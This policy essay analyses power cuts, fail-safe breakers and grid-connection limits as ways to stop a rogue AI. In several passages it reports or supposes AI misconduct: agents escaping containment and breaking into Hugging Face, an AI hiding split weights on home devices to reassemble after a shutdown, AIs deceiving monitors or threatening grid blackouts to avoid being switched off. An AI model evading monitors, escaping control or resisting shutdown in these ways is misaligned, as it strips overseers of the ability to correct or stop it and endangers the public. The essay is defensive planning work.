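Each of these islands is fragile because it is small. If one produces 500 MW, connecting a 50 MW neighborhood instantly raises its load by 10 percent. The neighborhood may also draw more than expected, since all its refrigerators and heaters come on together. If the frequency moves too far, the generators disconnect to avoid damage and the operators have to start that island again. *Weathering the Storm* (Stockton, 2026), a study of blackouts from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, reports that Spain needed about 16 hours to restore its transmission grid after the blackout of April 2025, and that several attempts to join islands failed.

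Restarting is much easier if a neighboring grid still works and can send power in. That is why many customers had electricity again within hours after the 2003 blackout, although more than two million in Michigan waited over 48 hours. Stockton writes that utilities in the continental United States have never had to use a blackstart to restore power. Texas came close in 2021, and Bill Magness, then head of its grid operator, said that recovery from a total blackout "could be weeks". Stockton expects the larger eastern and western grids to take even longer.

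Spain's experience suggests that Magness's estimate of weeks, which was for a state whose gas wells and pipelines had frozen, is too pessimistic for a grid with undamaged equipment and working neighbors. But an authority that blacked out an entire interconnection would have no working part of it to restart from, and couldn't guarantee that power would return the next day. A restored grid can also fail again. Cloudflare (2026) recorded drops in internet traffic when Cuba's national grid collapsed three times in the first quarter of 2026.

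### Gruetzemacher's three classes of response

A framework published in May 2026 ranks emergency measures by how much damage they do. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides responses to an out-of-control AI into three classes, and the three sizes of power cut fit them fairly well:

| Class | Measures | Matching power cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, and other steps that affect one facility at most | One data center |
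| 1 | Turning off groups of computers or cloud regions, cutting networks, disabling robots | All large AI sites in a region or country |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of power and other critical infrastructure | Whole areas of the grid |

Gruetzemacher would use a class of measures only when the harm from the AI is about as large as the harm the measures would cause. A long loss of power under Class 2 could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Class 2 would require a threat to humanity's control over its own future and extremely high confidence that the threat is real. Gruetzemacher admits that officials may not reach that confidence quickly, which is a serious weakness in an emergency plan.

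The framework also separates AI systems that are resisting people from accidents in which systems interact too fast for anyone to follow. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic cutoffs like those that halt stock trading during a crash. They act quickly and are easy to reset. If an AI is resisting, people should decide on each measure and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Automatic cutoffs are generally a poor choice for Class 2, since a false alarm would black out a country.

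Gruetzemacher's most useful argument is that preparing for a blackout makes leaders more likely to order one in time. Leaders who expect a blackout to cause mass deaths will hesitate to order one, even when they should. If the country has stored food and medicine, and hospitals have practiced working without the grid, the same order does less harm. In the formula for deciding whether to act, halving the harm from a cut also halves how sure officials need to be before ordering it. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI that knows people are prepared to cut the power may be less inclined to try to take over.

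The argument is sensible, but nobody has tested it on real leaders. Preparation could also make them too willing to cut power, leading to more mistaken cuts as well as more timely ones. That risk seems acceptable for a single data center but much less so for a grid. Stored food and hospitals that have practiced for outages are also useful in storms and wars, so a government doesn't have to believe in rogue AI to pay for them. Gruetzemacher thinks food is the easiest place to start, since researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but knows of no country that has acted on their work.

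### When the AI is already everywhere

Blacking out one country would leave copies of an AI running in others. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options the United States could use quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened people's survival. Vermeer finds none of them reliable.

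The most violent option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. The explosions would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then the result would be uncertain, because ordinary walls weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it about tenfold, and many data centers are much like that. The chips might survive while the power lines outside failed, in which case the pulse would amount to a very crude power cut. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and fire back. Vermeer thinks cutting power to the sites would probably be better when officials know which ones to target.

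Shutting down the internet would keep the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies, but wouldn't remove any of them. The internet has no central switch. The United States has some influence over its address directory, which turns names into the numbers computers use, because nine of the 12 organizations that run its top level are American. But other computers keep local copies that would last about a day, and a clever AI could use the numbers directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean visiting hundreds of sites around the world, and traffic would still travel through private cables and satellites. The people hunting the AI would also have to coordinate without the internet.

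The third option is to use other AI systems against the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from computer to computer and use up the capacity the rogue AI needs. Another kind, a hunter, would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them. Tight human control might make a hunter lose to an opponent without such limits, but loosening that control could let it become a second rogue AI. A hunter's main advantage is that people can give it whole data centers to run on, so a government that cuts power to its data centers would have to keep some trusted sites running for it.

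Vermeer concludes that governments should plan with other countries before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one. If no single country can reliably stop an AI that has spread everywhere, several countries cutting power to known sites at once may do better than any of the three options.

### Keeping essential services on

Stockton's study of war with China proposes preparing to split the US grid into multistate power islands that can each run alone, which could also make a regional blackout less harmful. The United States has three large synchronized grids, and a failure in one part of a grid can spread across the rest of it in seconds. The islands' borders would follow the areas of existing balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal, so each island would already have a control room and staff who know its power plants.

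Parts of a grid can keep running as separate islands, as two did in the 2003 blackout. The northeastern grid broke into pieces, and most went dark within minutes. One of the two large pieces that kept running covered much of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces, and the other was in western New York around the Niagara Falls power plant. They survived because their supply happened to match their demand. Stockton wants to choose the islands' borders in advance so that their survival doesn't depend on luck.

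Some islands would still be short of power. California, for example, imports so much electricity that it could never serve all its customers alone, so its operators would have to choose who stays connected. Large AI sites use so much power that, unless they run essential services, they would be obvious candidates to disconnect first. That would suit both the grid operators and an authority fighting an AI.

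An island of the grid contains both the hospital and the data center, and only the breakers at each site can cut power to one and not the other. Operators who know which breakers to open hardly need islands. Islands help when operators don't know, by letting them black out one area without causing outages in neighboring areas, then restart it with power from those areas. Essential services in the blacked-out area would still depend on their own power supplies.

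Those supplies are usually small. Many hospitals and bases have microgrids, local networks with their own generators, and nearly every hospital has at least a diesel engine. Stockton points out that some water utilities store enough diesel for seven to nine days, but many other facilities have enough for only a few. In a long blackout they would all depend on the same trucks for more fuel, and the trucks would be stuck in traffic because the signals were out. A hospital with its own power also needs water from an outside utility. So Stockton's islands could keep essential services running everywhere except in the area the authority has to black out, and only after years of work that utilities haven't begun.

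### How long to keep the power off

Each additional hour of an outage tends to do more harm than the one before. A company can survive a few hours without its computers, and a hospital can keep records on paper for a day. After several days, deliveries fail because suppliers can't see orders, and staff are exhausted from working around the problem. Gruetzemacher expects days-long disruptions of digital infrastructure to cause severe shocks to supply chains.

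The AI loses nothing by waiting out a power cut, because its stored weights will easily outlast the emergency orders described earlier, most of which expire within about a month. A power cut gives people time, and its value depends on how they use it.

Suppose 1,000 copies are hidden on other machines, investigators find half of the remaining copies each day, and the power cut costs $1 billion a day. They find 500 copies on the first day, at $2 million each. On the tenth day they find about one, at a cost of $1 billion. At some point it becomes cheaper to turn the power back on and watch carefully than to keep looking, even though a few copies probably remain. But if those copies could multiply freely once the power was back, stopping the search early would undo most of what the cut had achieved. The authority therefore needs a way to restore service without letting the AI operate as freely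 as before.

#### What to check first

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from neutralizing it, which means removing its ability to come back. If officials restore power after only containing the AI, the danger may be nearly as great as before the cut. The AI would not need to be cunning to return, because the cloud provider's software could restart the agent minutes after its servers start.

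An AI that planned ahead would be harder to stop. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when the emergency appears to be ending. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a large model scattered this way would run very slowly, but it could run considerably faster if it reached a data center that had just reopened.

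Gruetzemacher suggests starting machines in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, and requiring two people to identify themselves physically before anyone restarts power infrastructure. Combined with ordinary practice after a computer break-in, a careful restoration might go like this:

1. Investigators work out how the AI escaped control, close that route, and cancel every password and account it could have used.
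2. Staff remove the drives that held the AI and examine them on isolated machines. They also check the backups, because restoring an infected backup would bring the AI back.
3. Two authorized people approve the return of power. The site starts its cooling and then its computers, with the network cables still unplugged and automatic restarts turned off.
4. Staff start the machines in safe mode and check them before they run any customer's work.
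5. The site reconnects essential services first and other customers in groups, while someone watches for the earlier behavior. The grid operator sets how fast the load may rise.

Keeping the network unplugged in the third step lets officials restore power much earlier. Customers who need the network don't benefit, but engineers can do the slow checks with working machines. If the engineers missed something, the fifth step limits the damage because it lets them disconnect one group without stopping everyone again.

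The only nearly certain way to neutralize the AI is to replace the computers, which Gruetzemacher thinks governments would consider only after an enormous disaster. Destroying or confiscating drives would also take other customers' data. In September 2026, six months after drones damaged its data centers in the Gulf, Amazon said it could not recover data that existed only in one of its Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A power cut alone would not cause that kind of damage, but a hospital would still lose its data if the only copy was on a confiscated drive.

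### Why the same cut costs more each year

Downtime costs at the world's 2,000 largest companies rose 50 percent in two years, to an average of $300 million per company a year, according to figures from the software company Splunk in CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026). If the cost of a single outage grew at that rate, it would double in about three and a half years. It may be growing more slowly, because the total also rises when companies have more outages or longer ones.

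AI is probably adding to the increase. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a survey in which almost a quarter of companies already using AI made at least moderate use of agents. Governments are also adopting AI, for purposes ranging from office work to defense. An agent that has handled a hospital's scheduling for two years can be harder to replace during an outage than a chatbot that drafts letters, because the people who used to do the scheduling may have left.

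Customers can reduce the harm by spreading their systems over several zones or keeping a simpler backup, and some surely will. But the market analyst Jacob Bourne expects outages to "hit industries harder" as reliance on the cloud grows (The Star, *Internet services cut for hours by Amazon cloud outage*, 2025). He was speaking after an Amazon failure that also affected British government websites.

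Gruetzemacher describes how people could eventually depend on AI so heavily, and forget so many of the skills it replaced, that they could no longer agree to turn it off. The breakers would still work, but no responsible official would open them. A government that wants to keep the option of cutting the power has to maintain alternatives to AI while they still exist, for instance by making hospitals and utilities practice working without their AI systems for one day each year. Each drill would cost something, but it would also show officials how long they could safely leave the power off.

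## Whether a more capable AI could defeat a power cut

No AI can compute without electricity, so its intelligence no longer matters once a power cut has stopped its chips. A capable AI would have to interfere before then, while people are noticing the danger, finding the computers, deciding what to do, sending the order and operating the switch. Afterwards, copies on other machines could try to get the power restored. All of these steps depend on software, information or people, so a more capable AI has a better chance of disrupting them and defeating the power cut, though people can make many of the steps rely less on computers.

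### Noticing, locating and deciding

People can misjudge a danger even after an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool alerted OpenAI on June 27, 2026 to suspicious activity during a test. Responders traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the test could continue, although another team had seen an agent using the message board a month earlier. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face. On July 21, more than three weeks after the alert, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

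Hugging Face had even less information. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the company went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. At that point the police could not have told any utility which building to disconnect.

An AI that tries to hide is harder to detect, because most monitoring is itself software. Anthropic tested its AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that they missed 20 of the attacks all ten times and caught only 8 every time. These results imply an average detection rate of at least 23 percent. Even at that minimum, if detection were a matter of chance, the monitors would have missed only about three attacks all ten times. They evidently have blind spots that running them again doesn't fix.

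Electricity meters, network equipment run by another company, and complaints from victims might help show where the AI is running. This evidence is harder to falsify because it doesn't pass through the AI's own computers. A developer could also make the AI easier to locate by running its most capable models only in halls that have their own breakers, and keeping a printed list of which breaker feeds which hall, so that nobody has to rely on scheduling software that might be wrong or compromised.

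Companies can also settle part of the decision in advance. Under OpenAI's new procedure, an AI monitor that reads the models' written reasoning alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In June, the test continued unless someone decided to stop it. The June responders might have cleared the test even under the new rule, but such a rule gives an AI less opportunity to persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, a danger that Colgan and colleagues raise.

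### Sending the order

An order to a utility normally travels by phone, email or a control system, all of which run on computers. Colgan and colleagues warn that an AI might compromise these systems. The AI could then block the order, alter it, or learn about it early enough to prepare.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, the summary of a 2025 RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer the best-developed argument that people can protect a safeguard such as a power cut even against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They start from limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome: some problems take more computation than anyone could have, nobody can extract information that a message doesn't contain, and moving an object takes something physical that can move it. Engineers can use these limits to build security procedures that rule out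 attacks certain to work and leave the AI with ones that take time, may fail and may expose it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis and don't promise perfect protection.

In one example, Alice sends Bob a secret message, and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan is assumed to be more capable at each step, and Alice and Bob add a defense each time. First they move their keys offline, then they shield their equipment so that no radio signals leak out, and then they switch to codes that should resist quantum computers. Finally, in case AIvan can break those too, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key that is as long as the message and is used only once.

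A one-time pad can be as simple as a digit on paper. Suppose the message is the number of the site to disconnect, 7, and the sender and receiver both have a slip with the random digit 5. The sender adds the two and transmits the last digit of the total, 2. Even a superintelligence that intercepted the 2 would learn nothing about which site was chosen, because all ten possible slips are equally likely and each would give a different site.

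The control room also has to know that an order to cut power is genuine. The pad alone doesn't ensure this, because an attacker who changed the 2 to a 3 would send the crew to site 8. The paper should also carry a long random code for each site. An attacker who made one guess a second for a year would have about a one in three trillion chance of finding a 20-digit code.

The code protects the order from forgery but doesn't guarantee that it arrives. An AI that can't guess the code might still disable the phones, so the authority needs separate routes, such as a radio and a courier. Someone could also photograph the paper the code is written on. But those attacks require the AI to do something people may notice, which is what Vermeer and Heitzenrater want.

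*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, objects that human attackers have already beaten many of the safeguards the report relies on. Its main example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that reached machines at an Iranian nuclear site even though they weren't connected to the internet. The commentary also argues that the repeated security reviews RAND calls for could take years, which is too long if AI improves quickly. Both objections are serious for a plan to protect all of a country's infrastructure but weaker for a power cut, because a breaker can work without a computer and a utility could prepare the breakers for a few dozen large sites much sooner.

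### A breaker that only a hand can open

Operators usually open breakers through their control system, which is becoming more exposed to attack. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes AI tools entering real-time grid control, including language models that advise operators and can be manipulated by misleading text. Chinese operatives have already infiltrated the American grid, and federal cybersecurity oversight covers only 10 to 20 percent of the electricity system, according to Carnegie Mellon University. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes a senior energy official who says that the grid's expansion for AI gives adversaries more to attack, though the country has avoided a large-scale breach.

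A utility could avoid most of this exposure at a particular site by using a breaker that people can open only by hand. Most high-voltage breakers store the energy for opening in a spring, and a person can release it with a lever even if the control system is dead. Malware like Stuxnet can't infect the lever, because it runs no software. The automatic relays that protect the line from short circuits are computers, but if electricians remove the wiring for remote closing, a compromised relay can open the breaker but not close it.

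Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument therefore gives good support to power cuts as a lever, but the crew still has to receive the order, find the substation, get through the gate and pick the right breaker. An AI could interfere with any of these steps through a false map or an altered diagram. Printed diagrams, clear labels and ordinary metal keys make that much harder, and a crew that notices a mismatch between a diagram and the equipment has good reason to suspect interference.

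Sending a crew to pull the lever takes time. If they need an hour to get there, an AI that has found other hardware has an hour to copy itself. Most sites would do better to keep the remote control for cutting power, with the lever as a backup, and allow power to be restored only by hand. A hacker could still use the remote control to black out the data center, but not to turn it back on.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater also recommend that sensitive actions need approval from several people. For a power cut, this helps when restoring the power but is harmful when cutting it. Suppose three people are involved, and the AI has a 30 percent chance of keeping each of them from acting. If all three have to approve the cut, the AI needs to stop only one of them, and its chance of success is

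1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.66

If any of them can cut the power alone, the AI has to stop all three:

0.3<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.03

One person should be able to open the breaker, but closing it again should require several. Gruetzemacher would pair a two-person restart rule with a physical shutdown that nobody can bypass by hacking alone. Crews can enforce the restart rule without software by locking the breaker open with a clasp that holds several padlocks and stays shut until every owner has removed their own.

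The calculation assumes that the AI has to stop each person separately, but a failure of the whole phone network might stop all three at once. Three people who can each act alone will also order more mistaken cuts. That is acceptable for a hall that trains models but much less so for a building that runs hospital records.

### Switches that open by default

A fail-safe switch opens when a signal stops, so it doesn't need a command. Train brakes work this way. Air pressure holds them off, so a broken hose stops the train. Gruetzemacher recommends this design for AI cutoffs, so that the system disconnects if someone compromises the mechanism.

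With such a switch, an AI that disables communications turns itself off. To keep running, it would have to forge the signal, which random codes make nearly impossible, or rely on people to keep sending it. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested requiring each data center chip to receive a message from the authorities every minute to keep running. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that work only with a valid license, according to Axios. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says manufacturers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

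These chip designs stop the computation directly, whereas a fail-safe breaker at the substation only disconnects the grid and leaves the batteries and generators running. But the chip has to check the signal, and an AI might exploit the circuits and code that do this. A simple relay after the UPS could stop a whole row of racks with much less for an AI to exploit.

Mistaken shutdowns are the main drawback. Suppose a site needs one signal a minute to stay on, and one signal in a million gets lost. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the site would turn off by mistake about once every two years. If all 86 large sites on Epoch AI's list worked this way, there would be a mistaken shutdown somewhere about every eight days. Waiting for ten missed signals in a row would prevent nearly all of these, but it would delay intended shutdowns by ten minutes. A cable fault that lasted an hour would still turn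 the site off. A fault in a shared transmitter would turn off every site at once, which could endanger the grid, so each site should have its own transmitter.

The blog post *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) suggests a slower version. Mechanical breakers at data centers, internet providers and network hubs worldwide would trip at the same time every week unless a person at each site had reset them in the previous three hours. Rosenfeld hopes that an AI would hesitate to eliminate people it needs to reset the breakers.

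| Type of switch | What could keep the power on by mistake | What could cut it by mistake | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled breaker | A fault or intruder in the control system | A false command | Under a second after the command |
| Breaker that opens only by hand | A crew that never gets the order or goes to the wrong place | A crew's error | The drive to the site |
| Switch that needs a signal every minute | A forged signal, or a person who keeps sending the real one | A broken cable or transmitter | One to ten minutes |
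| Rosenfeld's weekly breaker | An operator who resets it out of habit | An operator who forgets | Up to a week |

A weekly trip is too slow to be the main defense, because an emergency that began at a random moment would last three and a half days on average before the next trip. Tripping every breaker at once is also a bad idea, since many operators might miss the same reset. The proposal is more useful as a backstop for a single site, in case nobody is left who can send an order.

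### The companies' own emergency stops

AI companies are building emergency stops too, mostly in software. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which can stop a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the block holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". This is much more precise than a power cut and doesn't disturb anyone else in the building, but it depends on the agent having no other credentials and on the blocking software being sound.

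An internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20, 2026, and the company's kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop it, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026). The company had improved its security after the Hugging Face attack, but the upgrades were insufficient and it paused training for a second time, Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses in which models have tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

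A software stop works only if the computer carries out the command. A power cut doesn't depend on the computer's response, but it affects everyone who uses the same equipment, and someone has to know where that equipment is. Once they know, cutting the power is easy. Vermeer told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", while a worldwide one is almost impossible.

The two methods work best together. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points to refineries and chemical plants, where standard systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Those systems usually have their own sensors and valves, so a fault in the ordinary controls doesn't disable them. A developer could similarly send the software command first and start a separate timer. If independent meters didn't show within ten minutes that the chips had stopped, the timer would cut power to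 the racks. In September that might have reduced the delay from two and a half hours to ten minutes, provided OpenAI knew which racks the model was using.

Feldgoise and colleagues add that the company able to shut down an AI may be neither its developer nor its owner. They advise finding out in advance who controls each kind of stop and how to reach them, and deciding how to check that the stop worked. A contact list requires no new technology, but it has to be kept on paper.

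### Whether an AI could hold the grid hostage

An AI might try to prevent a power cut by threatening to black out a whole region. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines how hard it would be to cause such a blackout, though it is mainly about people who use AI as a weapon. It estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout of around 100 million people for roughly a week, or about $143 per person per day. The estimate looks reasonable, because the 2003 blackout cost $80–200 per person per day, assuming each person affected lost power for about a day.

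GovAI estimates that the scenario is four orders of magnitude larger than any grid cyberattack on record. An attack on Ukraine in December 2015 cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours, or at most 56,000 customer-days. According to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*, an older scenario from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge leaves 93 million people without power and causes losses of up to $1 trillion. At GovAI's daily rate, losses would take about 75 days to reach $1 trillion, so the older scenario's worst case must assume a far longer blackout or much higher daily losses than GovAI does.

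GovAI looked at attacks that damage critical equipment and attacks that start and sustain a spreading blackout, and found no single technical obstacle to either that an AI could remove to make the attack easy. The difficulty is coordinating many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. This is reassuring about a small group of criminals with a capable chatbot, but less so about a large swarm of AI agents, which could have many skills and work on hundreds of targets at once. GovAI also considers attacks that cause $10 billion of damage qualitatively easier. At the same rate, that means about 10 million people without power for a week, enough to frighten a government.

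However, the AI also needs the grid. A week-long blackout would outlast the diesel at a typical data center. Gruetzemacher lists electricity among the things an AI needs to survive, along with data centers, networks, factories and robots. Unless it has many capable robots, the AI also needs human crews to repair the lines. An AI that destroyed the national grid would therefore probably destroy itself.

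The AI's own need for electricity makes a threat against the whole country's supply hard to believe, but it could threaten one region while running in another, on a different grid. It also has less reason to hold back once people are about to turn it off, because it would lose its electricity either way. A government should assume that an AI with access to grid controls might use them in the last minutes before a power cut. Utilities can reduce that danger by restricting remote access and putting crews at the most important substations before anyone orders the cut.

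GovAI notes that fear of retaliation restrains the countries that may already be able to carry out such an attack. A rogue AI has no cities to protect, so that fear wouldn't restrain it, though attacking could still end its chance of being left alone or bargained with. A successful nationwide hostage threat seems unlikely with today's grid and robots, but a regional one is plausible enough that officials should plan for it.

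### Becoming too costly to switch off

An AI may not have to defeat a power cut if people come to depend on it first. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* calls this kind of problem "un-unpluggability" and describes six properties that cause it. The system may act too fast for people to react, hide its power or its aims, have no single point of failure, become essential to things people value, defend itself, or spread. The essay argues that enough of any one of these properties can make a system very hard to turn off.

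The six properties probably won't arrive together. Developers are already working on speed, redundancy and usefulness because customers want fast, reliable and useful AI services, and people come to depend on useful services. Developers have less reason to want a system that hides, defends itself or spreads without permission, so the essay expects these properties to appear later, mostly in systems that understand their own situation. It expects the first practical obstacle to be the harm that a shutdown would do to others. Emotional attachment could matter as much as money, since people who regard an AI as a friend may oppose turning it off. Dependence could therefore make a power cut too harmful before the AI does anything that would make people want one.

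The earlier formula for deciding whether to act shows how quickly this could happen. In its example, officials needed at least a 10 percent chance of being right. If the cost of an outage doubles every three and a half years, as the figures on downtime suggest it might, that threshold rises to 20 percent after three and a half years, 40 percent after seven and 80 percent after ten and a half. If the AI's copies spread and halve the chance that a cut works, the threshold doubles again. A more dangerous AI would lower the threshold, but only if officials recognized the danger.

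The best response is to cut power early and to practice doing so. Briefly cutting power to one hall causes little disruption before anyone depends on it, and regular cuts prevent that dependence because customers have to arrange for another site to take over. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends that AI developers set clear rules for escalating an incident and run regular training exercises. An exercise that actually turns off the power would also test the phone list, the diagrams, the breakers and the controls that keep the generators from starting.

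Such exercises would be fairly cheap. A gigawatt of current AI hardware would rent for about $3.75 million an hour, at the price per H100 used earlier. Turning off a 100 MW building for an hour would therefore cost about $375,000 in lost computing. Four drills a year would cost about $1.5 million, plus the cost of restarting. An AI might learn the procedure from the drills, but that knowledge wouldn't help it close a hand-operated breaker.

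Early cuts still depend on someone noticing the danger in time, and companies have reasons to wait. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even if a company has one, because stopping a system costs it money and gives its competitors an advantage. OpenAI has paused twice despite these incentives, but both times only after its agents had escaped. A government could make early stops more likely by requiring every large developer to hold the same drills, so that taking part puts none of them at a disadvantage.

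## Refusing or rationing grid connections to slow AI growth

A government can limit how much computing power companies add by refusing grid connections to planned data centers, delaying them or attaching conditions. This takes years to have much effect, but nobody loses a service they already rely on. Several governments have limited data centers in this way, mostly to keep electricity bills down, protect water supplies or keep the grid reliable, and hardly any did it because of AI risk.

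### From application to live connection

Texas publishes its procedure in unusual detail. A site that wants 75 MW or more goes through roughly these steps, according to ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025):

1. The developer applies to the company that owns the local transmission lines and states how much power it wants and when.
2. That company's engineers model the grid with the new load, including what happens if a line fails. ERCOT reviews their studies.
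3. The developer signs the agreements and puts up money for the new equipment. If it hasn't done so within 180 days, ERCOT can start to cancel the project.
4. The transmission company builds the connection, and ERCOT adds the site to the computer model its operators use.
5. ERCOT approves the first delivery of power. The site may then increase its load only in the stages set out in its plan.

An authority could intervene at any of these steps, even after the developer has finished the building.

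Engineers used to study each connection request separately, but one large new project could invalidate the studies for nearby projects. In June 2026 Texas approved a system that studies requests in batches (ERCOT, 2026). A project in the first batch may get all the power it requested, part of it, or nothing until a later batch. ERCOT plans to tell developers their amounts in spring 2027 and publish the final plan that fall. Texas therefore already rations connections, but it bases the amounts on how much power its transmission lines can carry.

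The Texas queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024, according to Latitude Media, to 438 GW by mid-2026, five times the state grid's record demand. Data centers accounted for nearly 90 percent of the 438 GW. Much of the queued load will never be built. In April 2026, projects totaling 321 GW had no completed study, and only 5.9 GW of large loads was running, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. A government that refused nine-tenths of the queue would still leave room for seven times the large load running in April, so to slow AI it would have to cap the power that sites actually receive.

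Data centers in the main US markets wait more than four years on average for a grid connection, according to figures from the property company JLL cited in Nixon's *Why Are Data Centers Waiting Years for a Grid Connection?*. New grid infrastructure takes five to 15 years to plan and build, compared with one to three for a data center, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Electrical Contractor reports that large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20 percent of the data center capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Shortages are therefore already slowing AI somewhat, even though no one has decided to slow it.

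### Who can say no

Utilities usually have a legal duty to serve customers in their area, so they tend to delay connections rather than refuse them. Grid expert Rob Gramlich says utilities don't generally connect customers they can't serve reliably (Fortune, 2026). Data centers may have to wait years for full service or accept a provisional connection. Local governments can refuse permission to build, and state regulators and legislatures can change the rules for everyone.

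The authority of American grid operators is less clear. In November 2025 the independent monitor of PJM's electricity market filed a complaint with FERC, seeking to establish that PJM could refuse large loads it could not serve. The monitor had earlier proposed making them wait until there was enough generation and transmission, according to RTO Insider. FERC denied the complaint for not meeting procedural requirements, which it said was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues" (quoted in NYSRC, 2026). That left the question open, and FERC later returned much of it to the states when it rejected PJM's curtailment plan.

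Most officials reforming connection rules want to connect data centers faster. FERC ordered six grid operators to show within 60 days that their rules met its criteria for fast connections and consumer protection, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*. In Britain, where data centers account for about 73 GW of the queue, Ofgem's *Proposed data centre connection reforms* (2026) would charge them a commitment fee and require them to meet milestones. Ofgem wants to remove speculative projects, partly so that sites in the government's AI Growth Zones can connect sooner, as HSF Kramer (2026) explains. Texas has considered similar tests, including proof of land ownership and equipment orders, according to CSIS's *The Texas Energy Reference Design*. These tests are meant to show whether a project is real, not whether its computers will train a dangerous model.

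### Using energy rules for AI safety

*The AI Pentad, the CHARME2D Model* (Gao, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) calls energy supply a key lever over AI because governments can approve, restrict or modify energy projects. It reviewed AI laws as of June 2024 and found that those of the European Union and China did not regulate AI's energy use. Ulrik Horn, who works on the electric grid, argues that the grid's heavy regulation offers AI safety "opportunities for quick wins".

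A fuller version of the proposal would use energy regulation in four ways:

- **Monitoring:** A developer that wants a very large connection would have to disclose who will use the computers and whether they will train or run leading models. Auditors would check the answers.
- **Pacing:** Regulators would release power in stages, and a site would have to pass a safety review before each expansion.
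- **Shutdown:** Every large site would need a tested way to stop, including its generators.
- **Conditional access:** Sites that met the requirements would get faster connections or a more secure supply than sites that didn't.

Utilities would connect a site once a competent AI or security agency had approved it, much as they already wait for an electrical inspector's approval before connecting a new building. They wouldn't have to judge whether a model is safe themselves.

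Some governments and utilities already treat computation as a special kind of load. Hydro-Québec has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners that use at least 50 kW. It can make them cut their load to 5 percent of its recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. The European Union requires data centers above 500 kW to report their energy use every year, but not what they compute.

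The proposal's supporters concede that electricity is less concentrated than chips, and that developers can generate their own power, move abroad, divide their computers among smaller sites or describe AI work as ordinary cloud computing. They also acknowledge that energy regulators may lack the authority or expertise, that companies may lobby until the rules have little effect, and that a government could use the disclosures for surveillance or to favor certain firms. They therefore present energy rules as an extra layer of defense that deserves study, and don't yet recommend a particular law.

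A limit on megawatts restricts computation less over time, because each generation of chips does more with the same power. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40 percent more efficient each year. At that rate, an operator can double a site's computing power in about two years by replacing the chips, without drawing more electricity. Software is improving too. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. A cap on power would therefore have to be lowered regularly to hold computation steady.

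### Ireland, Singapore and the November votes

Ireland has one of the longest records of restricting data center connections. In November 2021 its energy regulator told grid companies to consider three things before offering a data center a connection: whether the local grid was already strained, whether the site could bring enough generation or storage to cover its own demand, and whether it would use less power when asked. *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) notes that operators who rent out servers would have to update their contracts to allow for such reductions. The grid operator, EirGrid, indicated that new sites around Dublin were unlikely to get a connection before 2028.

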